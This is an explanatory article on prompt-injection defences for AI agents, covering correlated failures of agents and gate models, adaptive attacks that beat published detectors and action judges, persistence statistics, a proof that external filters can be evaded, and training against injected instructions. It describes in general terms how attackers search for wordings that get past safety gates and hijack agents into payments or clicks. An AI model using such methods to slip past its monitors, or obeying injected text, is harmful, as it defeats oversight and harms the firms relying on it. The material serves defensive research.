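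A detector that scans every incoming text has a firmer limit. If it misses 5% of a set of attacks, then at most 5% of that same set can both escape it and move the agent. Within that limit, the overlap depends on the correlation r between the two failures. With failure rates p and q,

P(both fail) = pq + r × √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )

For failure rates of 20% and 5%, a correlation of zero gives 1%, and a correlation of 0.2 gives about 2.7%.

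In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the commands (9.5%). Both missed 110 (10.4%), out of a possible 116, the number that auto mode allowed. The errors therefore tended to coincide, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. Auto mode missed 12.1% of the commands that testers had approved but only 4.2% of those they had refused. This overlap is between people and a model, though, and two language models have much more in common.

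### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

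More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity, and warns of correlated failures as people leave more oversight to AI. A stronger gate should still make fewer mistakes, but those it does make are more likely to be ones a strong agent would make too.

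A gate can be wrong about a dangerous action only by approving it, so what matters is how often two models fail on the same item, rather than how often they give the same wrong answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this for 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Part of the correlation presumably exists because some questions are hard for every model, but that shouldn't reassure a developer, since some attacks may be hard for every model too.

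Adding more judges and taking a vote is therefore less useful than it may seem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a legal benchmark on which a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A firm could use this by blocking an action whenever any gate objects, but it would also block more harmless actions. With 15 gates that each independently stop 1% of harmless actions, it would block about 14% of them.

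None of these studies paired an agent with a gate. Kang and colleagues came closer in a comparison on 50 airline tasks, counting a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. GPT-5.4 alone succeeded on 46% of the tasks, and on 50% when it also had to review its own calls against the policy and a checklist. With a separate gate, the success rate was 52% when the gate ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 58% when it ran on GPT-5.4.

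The differences are small in absolute terms, since four points is two tasks and twelve is six. Still, a second copy of the same model helped more than asking the agent to check itself. PromptArmor's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4.1 followed injected instructions as an agent but recognised nearly all of them as a guard. Two copies of a model evidently don't make all the same errors, because their jobs and inputs differ. Kang and colleagues always used a gate from the same company as the agent, so their results can't show whether another company's model would have caught more.

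A shared input can also make two unrelated models fail together. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines tools whose output misdescribes what they did. The agent reads this output before answering, and the verifier reads it before judging the answer. Buying the verifier from a different company doesn't correct the output. At the joinery firm, a second model may be more useful if it has the supplier's entry from the firm's records than if it has only the stranger's email.

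### Searching for a wording

Anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, so an attacker can test different wordings on their own machine before sending anything to the victim. Trębacz and colleagues note that Auto-review's code is public, and Anthropic provides a command that prints auto mode's default rules. This openness also lets independent researchers test the gates. Keeping the rules secret would slow an attacker down, but the attacker could still learn from the gates' verdicts.

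When a gate refuses a call, a hijacked agent may propose the same action in another form. If the gate missed 5% of such attempts independently, the chance of at least one getting through would be 14% after three tries and 92% after fifty. Stopping the agent after three refusals in a row, as both auto mode and Auto-review do, therefore considerably reduces this risk. The real figures should be lower, because a gate that has refused an action once will probably refuse a close variant.

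The limit on retries doesn't stop an attacker from rehearsing on their own copy of the system or targeting many victims. If an email works once in a thousand attempts and 10,000 firms' agents open it, it should produce about ten payments, even if no agent retries.

An attacker faces a fixed defence only until the developer revises it. After Apollo Research had attacked auto mode and Anthropic had strengthened it, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic reports that auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over all of Apollo's attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but a revision can also let through wordings that used to fail.

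### Theoretical limits on filters

A more general argument comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a filter outside a language model can't always recognise the prompts that would make the model produce something harmful. The proof shows that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist an adversarial source and a language model such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, yet no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

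The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker picks two secret prime numbers p and q, publishes their product n along with a number r, and uses as a key

r^(2^t) mod n

The key is the remainder when r, raised to the power 2^t, is divided by n, the product of two primes p and q. Without p and q, the only known way to get the key is to square r over and over, t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver has to square ten times. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes the key as 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes, with t chosen so that the model can finish the squarings but the filter can't.

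The adversarial source encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found by solving a puzzle. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each token. Here the puzzle and the encrypted request replace those numbers, so the prompt reads just like an innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that refused such prompts would have to refuse the innocent ones as well.

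Ball and colleagues built this model for the proof and accept that its behaviour is contrived. No ordinary agent is known to solve puzzles hidden in its email. They argue that cryptographic weaknesses that looked just as artificial have later led to real thefts, including the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that today's agents are vulnerable to this attack.

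The proof also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. That argument is less convincing for agents. A developer may well have two equally capable models and use one as a gate because it receives different information, as with PolicyGuard's paired models. Other versions of the theorem cover more powerful filters, but in those the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses, so the model is in effect collaborating with the attacker.

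Another result covers filters that check the model's output, and it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It depends on harm that nobody can compute efficiently from the text, somewhat like a business plan whose damage appears only once a company has carried it out. A further result covers filters that may rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as AttriGuard rewrites tool results. If a watermarking method can hide a mark that survives certain edits, a harmful request can be hidden so that it survives them too.

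Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can achieve safety with filters outside the model. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no method of building such filters works for every possible model. A filter might still work well for one particular agent, and the theorems don't establish how often it would miss an attack or how hard it is to find a wording that gets past it. They also apply only to filters that must judge from text whether something is harmful. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the firm has already approved doesn't depend on that judgment. Whatever is hidden in the stranger's email, the money can't go to the stranger's account, though the agent might still pay a genuine supplier twice.

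## What tests of a gate show

The company that sells the joinery firm its bookkeeping agent may want to know whether the gate would stop the timber email. The easiest test is to collect 200 malicious emails, run the agent on each and count the payments that go out. These emails are a fixed attack set, because they stay the same whatever the gate does. The test takes little work, is repeatable and allows a fair comparison between two versions of a gate. But the emails usually predate the gate, and its developer may even have trained it on similar ones. A low attack success rate therefore shows that the gate handles these emails, but is weak evidence that it would stop one somebody writes next week.

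A transfer test uses attacks developed against a different model. It imitates an attacker who can't query the firm's agent but has practised on another one. If many of the attacks succeed, the two systems share weaknesses. If few do, the target may be robust, or it may have weaknesses of its own that nobody has looked for.

In an adaptive test, the attacker tries an email on the defended system, learns from the result and writes a better one. A success proves that an attack can get past the gate. If every attempt fails, the test shows only that this attacker didn't find a way past, and the result means little without knowing how many attempts were made and what the attacker knew.

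Narisetty and colleagues complain that people have read good results on fixed sets as resistance to attackers.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how large the difference can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

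All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. They require access to the model's weights and are still unreliable on text, and the team used them on only one defence.
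- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding it when its texts come closer to succeeding.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of texts. One language model writes variations on the promising ones and another scores the results, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers competed in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, two defences that only change the agent's prompt had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search beat both more than 95% of the time.

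The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them took part and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Withstanding this kind of search is therefore roughly equivalent to withstanding one skilled attacker, a much weaker result than withstanding attacks by hundreds of people.

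A defence that is "broken" in this sense can still be useful if attackers need far more tries to get through. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a summarising task, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as caused by injected text. In the contest's MELON scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it. These per-submission rates are rough. In the scenario for Meta's detector PromptGuard 2, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the detector and 23.8% with it. A detector can hardly make an agent easier to fool, so the difference probably reflects who was trying and how.

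MELON also gives some idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with the full design.

### The detectors' results

Four of the 12 defences were detectors. Three are small classifiers (PromptGuard, PIGuard and one from the company Protect AI), and the fourth is Model Armor, a commercial Google product. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's "important message" template, and the median leaves out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

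| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the fixed attack's success, so the search only confirmed that they gave this agent little protection. A fixed test would have misjudged PIGuard, because it stopped every fixed attack yet the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard was still the hardest of the four to beat, but the agent completed barely half as many user tasks with it as without it. A detector that stops a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay as resistant if it were adjusted to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

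A fixed attack also cannot test a detector if the attack fails without one. The template never worked on another agent, GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so every detector got a perfect score, as would a detector that never raised an alarm. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 75% with PromptGuard, 81% with Protect AI's detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard.

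Many of the successful texts contained no obvious command and looked like routine business messages.

The search had advantages that the stranger who wrote the timber email would lack. It received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic objects that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to notice. That objection is fair for a stranger emailing one firm, but it is less reassuring for a product that anyone can install and practice attacking. The median successful search against these detectors needed fewer than 50 queries.

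### An action judge under adaptive attack

None of the 12 defences compared a proposed action with the user's request, so the results apply to action judges only by analogy. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) directly tested an action judge called DeAction. It assesses each click or keystroke of a web agent using the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the current screenshot.

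The attacks are pop-ups on local copies of ten websites. Each looks like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button leads to the attacker's page or starts a download. The button's destination is in the page's code and doesn't appear on the screen. Zhang and colleagues combined six pop-ups, three harmful outcomes and ten sites to make 180 pages, and ran each page three times. They tested a browser agent, which receives a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and a computer-use agent, which receives only the screenshot. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that also served as DeAction's judge.

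In the adaptive version, a language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from it. The destination and the harmful outcome stayed the same. Averaged over ten or eleven defences, the revised pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time on both agents.

That average exaggerates what adapting achieved, because most of the defences had failed already. With no defence, the original pop-ups succeeded 89.3% of the time on the browser agent, and several defences left this figure unchanged or slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues also ran an older set of pop-ups that state the malicious request openly. Putting the three attacks side by side for the browser agent shows where each defence failed:

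| Defence | Older pop-ups, open request | New pop-ups, hidden purpose | New pop-ups, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | not applicable |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (action judge) | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard fits the pattern from the 12 defences, since it held up reasonably well until an attacker adapted to it. WARD-2B and DeAction failed before any attacker adapted to them, scoring perfectly on one fixed set but badly on another. On the computer-use agent, adapting the attack made more difference to DeAction, raising the attack success rate from 60.9% to 88.3%.

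DeAction's main difficulty was that it had to judge a click without being given the button's destination. The gate in the timber case has the same problem with an account number it can't check. DeAction did better when the pop-up asked for something unrelated to the task, such as permission to send notifications.

DeAction also raised many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran the browser agent 60 times on harmless pages, some with an ordinary cookie banner, and it interrupted 43 of the runs. In this setting, DeAction interrupted harmless runs more often than it prevented harm in malicious ones. With the computer-use agent, it interrupted only 5 of 60 harmless runs.

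Retraining a detector on the new attacks stopped them but also caused many false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on their own pop-ups, the success rate of attacks on the browser agent fell from 87.0% to zero. But when they replaced the malicious notices with legitimate ones, the retrained detector raised an alarm 76.7% of the time, up from 1.1% before retraining, so it seems to have learned to flag pop-ups whether or not they are malicious.

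Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between agents. They took pages that had succeeded against Qwen in at least two of three runs and tried them, unchanged, on agents running Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. With DeAction still in place, between 87% and 95% of the runs ended in the attacker's intended action. This shows that an attacker can practise on one agent and then attack a different agent behind the same gate. The test kept the same gate throughout, so it doesn't show whether attacks carry over to a different one.

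All these models are much weaker than the ones behind auto mode or Auto-review. A stronger judge would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would still need information about where the button leads.

### Trajectory Labs

The Trajectory Labs evaluation was a transfer test, since its attacks were optimised against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had no access to the 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts (ten per scenario) succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode.

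By the rule of thumb for tests with no successes, 720 independent runs would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence, since an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be 3/72, or about 4%. Between these extremes,

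effective number of runs = 720 ÷ (1 + 9r)

where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 effective runs and a limit of about 2.3%. The data can't determine r, because every run had the same result. None of these limits applies to an attacker who tunes attacks against auto mode itself.

The zero provides even less evidence, almost none, about the gate's own contribution. Anthropic gives an average success rate of 0.09% for its models without auto mode. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode had blocked nothing, two successes would still be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻², or about 14%. The result is, however, good evidence that these models resist this set of attacks.

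OpenAI's Auto-review had more successful attacks to block, and it cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. If the 72 scenarios are the only independent trials, the 95% ranges are wide, roughly 12% to 30% without review and 2% to 14% with it. But both conditions used the same scenarios, so a reduction this large is unlikely to be luck. The evaluation therefore provides more information about Auto-review than about auto mode, although Anthropic presents it as evidence for auto mode.

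The Trajectory Labs test is a poor basis for ranking the two companies' gates. The agents behind the gates differ greatly in how often they follow an injection, and the ranking might have been different if the testers had optimised the attacks against an OpenAI model. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards that both companies build into theirs. The test predates the current version of Auto-review.

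Anthropic reports a more useful test of auto mode in the Opus 5 system card. It ran agents in 129 browser environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and in 81 of the 129 environments. With auto mode, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. For Claude Mythos 5, auto mode reduced the success rate from 29.7% to zero. About 400 attempts succeeded against each model without safeguards, so the agents' own resistance can't explain these results.

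Even so, the test combines auto mode's detector and its classifier, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed. The unprotected agent is an artificial baseline because the product always runs the detector. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive but doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks after auto mode blocked them.

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) reports a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that one of his attacks got past auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison later agreed that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection.

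### Apollo Research's retest

In a two-week project, Apollo Research tested auto mode's gate separately from the agent. The researchers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, so they could test the gate without first hijacking an agent. The resulting miss rate is for synthetic attacks, not for calls that a hijacked agent proposed.

After Anthropic strengthened the gate, its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Apollo had held back, the gate caught about half of its earlier misses and missed about 2% of its earlier catches. Applied to all the attacks, those shares would give

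0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.078

or 7.8%. The reported 7% is slightly lower, which could be rounding or could mean that the changes helped a little more on the attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic.

The retest used the same attacks as the first test so that the gate's results before and after the change could be compared. It therefore doesn't show how the revised gate would do against an attacker who searches it for new weaknesses. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

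### Repeated attempts

The best-known figures on persistence are for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as coding results from a tool that adapts its attacks, but they appear to have mixed up two tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the figures to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for the model reports results at one, ten and a hundred attempts only for Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark. That benchmark is a transfer test, because it draws on stored attacks that had worked on several models.

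The card's separate coding results do come from an adaptive tool. When Opus 4.5 used extended thinking, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200 attempts. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

The measured rates on the tool-use benchmark are lower than the 38% and 99% that independent attempts would give, because the chance differs between scenarios. If p is the chance of success per attempt in a given scenario, then

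success within k attempts = E[ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ ]

where E is the average over scenarios. A very simple mixture comes close to all three figures. Suppose 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable, and in the other 63% each attempt has a 7.5% chance. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34% and a hundred attempts 63%. Other mixtures could fit as well, and this one surely isn't exactly right. But it illustrates how a single-attempt rate below 5% can coexist with a majority of situations in which a patient attacker nearly always wins.

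Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models' scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish them well. The replacement uses 1,130 stored attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that with one attempt, these attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the reported rates were 2.0% and 20.0%, respectively.

The newer card's coding test gives the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which is more useful for judging persistence. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but over 200 attempts per scenario they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. The attacking tool had practised on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. (The 10.0% for Opus 4.5 isn't comparable, because Gray Swan's tool has changed since then.)

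With Anthropic's injection detector on, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 fell to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to 4 of the 40. For Mythos 5, the success rate hardly changed (0.45% without the detector, 0.41% with it), and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The detector can't have created new weaknesses, so that rise is presumably chance, and the fall in broken scenarios for Opus 5 could be partly chance too.

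Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

A safeguard can even look effective against a single attempt but make no difference when the attacker can try many times. In the older system card, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating a computer with extended thinking. Safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 85.7% of cases without the safeguards and 92.9% with them.

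## Training models to rank instructions by their source

If the joinery firm's agent ignored the instructions in the stranger's email, the second model would have nothing to block. Developers have tried to make agents better at ignoring such instructions by labelling outsiders' text more clearly and by training the agent's model to give less weight to instructions from less trusted sources.

### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

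The least demanding defences change only the agent's context and involve no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes spotlighting, which labels the untrusted text. In its simplest form, the program puts special symbols before and after the text, and the system prompt includes a rule that the model must never obey instructions between them. In datamarking, the program inserts a special token throughout the text. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads a genuine instruction last.

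Google tried a version for Gemini that inserted a token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical trigger phrases. So the inserted tokens seem to have made particular phrases less effective more than they helped the model identify untrusted text.

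*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the delimiter version with sandwiching on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 33.3% with no defence, 29.1% with delimiters and 17.1% with sandwiching. Delimiters made almost no difference against an attack that forges the markers separating one speaker from another (45.7%, compared with 46.2% without them). In 2025, researchers tested 12 defences, including these two, with adaptive attacks, and their search succeeded against each of these two more than 95% of the time.

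### Separate channels for instructions and data

A model that hasn't been trained with source labels may give them little weight. *StruQ* (2024) therefore combines labels with training. Its front end, which is ordinary software, puts the developer's prompt in one channel and the data in another. *StruQ* then takes models that have had no instruction training and teaches them to follow only instructions in the prompt channel.

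Some of the training examples have an injected instruction in the data, and the target is the answer the model should give if the injection weren't there. For an agent, the objective is to minimise

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ) ]

H′ₜ is the contaminated context at step t, aₜ is the action that a correct agent took in the clean version, π is the probability the model gives that action, and E is the average over examples. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the right payment call a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

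StruQ reported in 2024 that its models withstood many kinds of injection written by people and resisted attacks written by optimisation methods better than before. Those results predate most of today's agents.

### Preference training

StruQ's training shows the model the right reply but never the reply the attacker wants. *SecAlign* (2024) uses both. Each training example has three parts: an input x that contains an injection, a good reply y₊ that answers the user, and a bad reply y₋ that answers the injection. A common objective for such data, called direct preference optimisation, is

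L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, β is a scaling constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the good reply gains probability relative to the bad one. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the good reply and cut that of the bad reply to a tenth. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.55. SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack its developers tested to 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

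*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) changed how the examples are made. It takes an ordinary task from a public dataset, picks another task at random and inserts its instruction at a random place in the first task's data. The original model then writes a reply to each instruction, so training doesn't also shift its style towards someone else's. The injected instructions are as ordinary as the real ones and differ only in their position in the data, which should keep the model from learning merely that uploads or payments are suspicious.

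In SecOPD, a 2026 successor, the model acts on the contaminated text, and a teacher model that receives the clean version corrects the model's output. The agent learns from its own mistakes instead of copying recorded actions.

### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only between instructions and data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a ranking with more levels. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and suggested that models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. They ranked the system prompt above the user, and the user above tool output. OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

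Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact form. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Going down the ranks, let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the instructions at level i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Ranking instructions by source settles conflicts between them. If the joinery firm's system prompt forbids sending files outside the company and an email asks for the payroll file, the agent can't obey both, so under the rule it ignores the email's request. The timber email is different because the manager wants the invoices paid and the email only supplies an account number. Paying that account satisfies both, so the rule as written lets the agent follow the email. The two instructions conflict only if somebody has told the agent to pay only the accounts in the firm's records.

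OpenAI's training data for this rule consists of simple tasks that a short Python program can grade. In a typical task, the system prompt contains a secret PIN, and an attacking model writes the lower-ranked message that follows. The attacking model tests its message on the model in training and revises it a limited number of times. The model in training then answers several times, and the answers that respect the higher-ranked instruction earn a reward. Some tasks say that a password isn't confidential, and refusing to repeat it counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, the model's average score for helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

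The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training tasks contain no tool output, yet the share of attacks the model resisted on OpenAI's internal test of fixed injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%. On a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. People who could revise their attacks and earned a bonus for success succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts against the trained model.

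*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when the instruction it overrides comes from a more privileged level.

Training a model to rank instructions by their source also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that when the surrounding program puts text under a privileged marker, this training leads the model to give that text more influence. One example is a main agent's instructions to a subagent, which take the place of the user's message.

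Some researchers have changed the architecture. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to add a second list that stands for the source:

input for token i = E(tokenᵢ) + R(roleᵢ)

Every token then carries its own label, instead of depending on a marker that may be thousands of tokens back. The program assigns the label, so an outsider can't write it into an email. But the model still has to learn from examples how much weight to give the label, so other cues in the text could in principle outweigh it, as they outweigh ordinary role markers.

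### Training against an attacker that learns

This training needs example attacks, and a model can overfit to the ones it gets. To address this, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an internal model that writes injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training as self-play in *GPT-Red*. The program stops an agent partway through an ordinary task and lets GPT-Red edit one thing an outsider could control, such as an email body or a file. GPT-Red tries drafts on the agent and submits the best. The program then updates both models, rewarding GPT-Red if the attack works and the agent if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task.

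In early experiments with a single defender, the attacking model often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made it look for the weakness of each.

This training includes browser agents. In some tasks, GPT-Red edits the text of one website before the agent reads it. In others, the agent works from screenshots, as OpenAI's Atlas browser agent does, and GPT-Red controls a banner advertisement or a comment box. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text.

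OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a rerun of a public red-teaming contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in the same setting, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on attacks from that same model. On sets of strong attacks, tasks and domains that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, though some of the failures may be grading errors. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, whose attacks came from a different source, 19% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when Codex ran without its gate. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

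### Why 7,132 attacks taught less than 4,282

An attacking model that breaks more tasks can produce worse training data. He et al. tested two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by running each against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and keeping every injection that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways, two of which revised the attack over about 250 attempts per task. Under the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's injections failed on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

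PISmith's extra successes probably came from applying the same few techniques to more tasks. Both tools have a component meant to keep the attacks varied, but it measures wording. RL-Hammer compares the phrases or the overall meaning of its texts, and its developers found that their model could satisfy this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith rewards less predictable word choice, and reduces that reward once attacks start to work. Two injections may use the same technique, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, but share hardly any words because one mentions a bank account and the other a calendar.

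To measure technique, He and colleagues had a language model explain in general terms how each successful injection diverts the agent. They reduced thousands of these explanations to 32 recurring techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully a collection's techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, while PISmith's stagnated or gradually fell after the first few rounds.

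Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns an additional reward:

coverage reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

A working attack earns no bonus if known techniques explain it completely, and a bonus of 0.8 if they explain a fifth of it. The program updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus by returning to an earlier technique. PIPETTE-Red's score on the unfamiliar attacks reached about 0.6. With PIPETTE-Red's collection, the worst result for Qwen3-4B under the same reinforcement learning fell to 20%.

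PIPETTE-Red also gathered 8,299 injections, more than either rival, so the improvement over them can't be attributed to variety alone. The study also doesn't show that extra attacks do harm.

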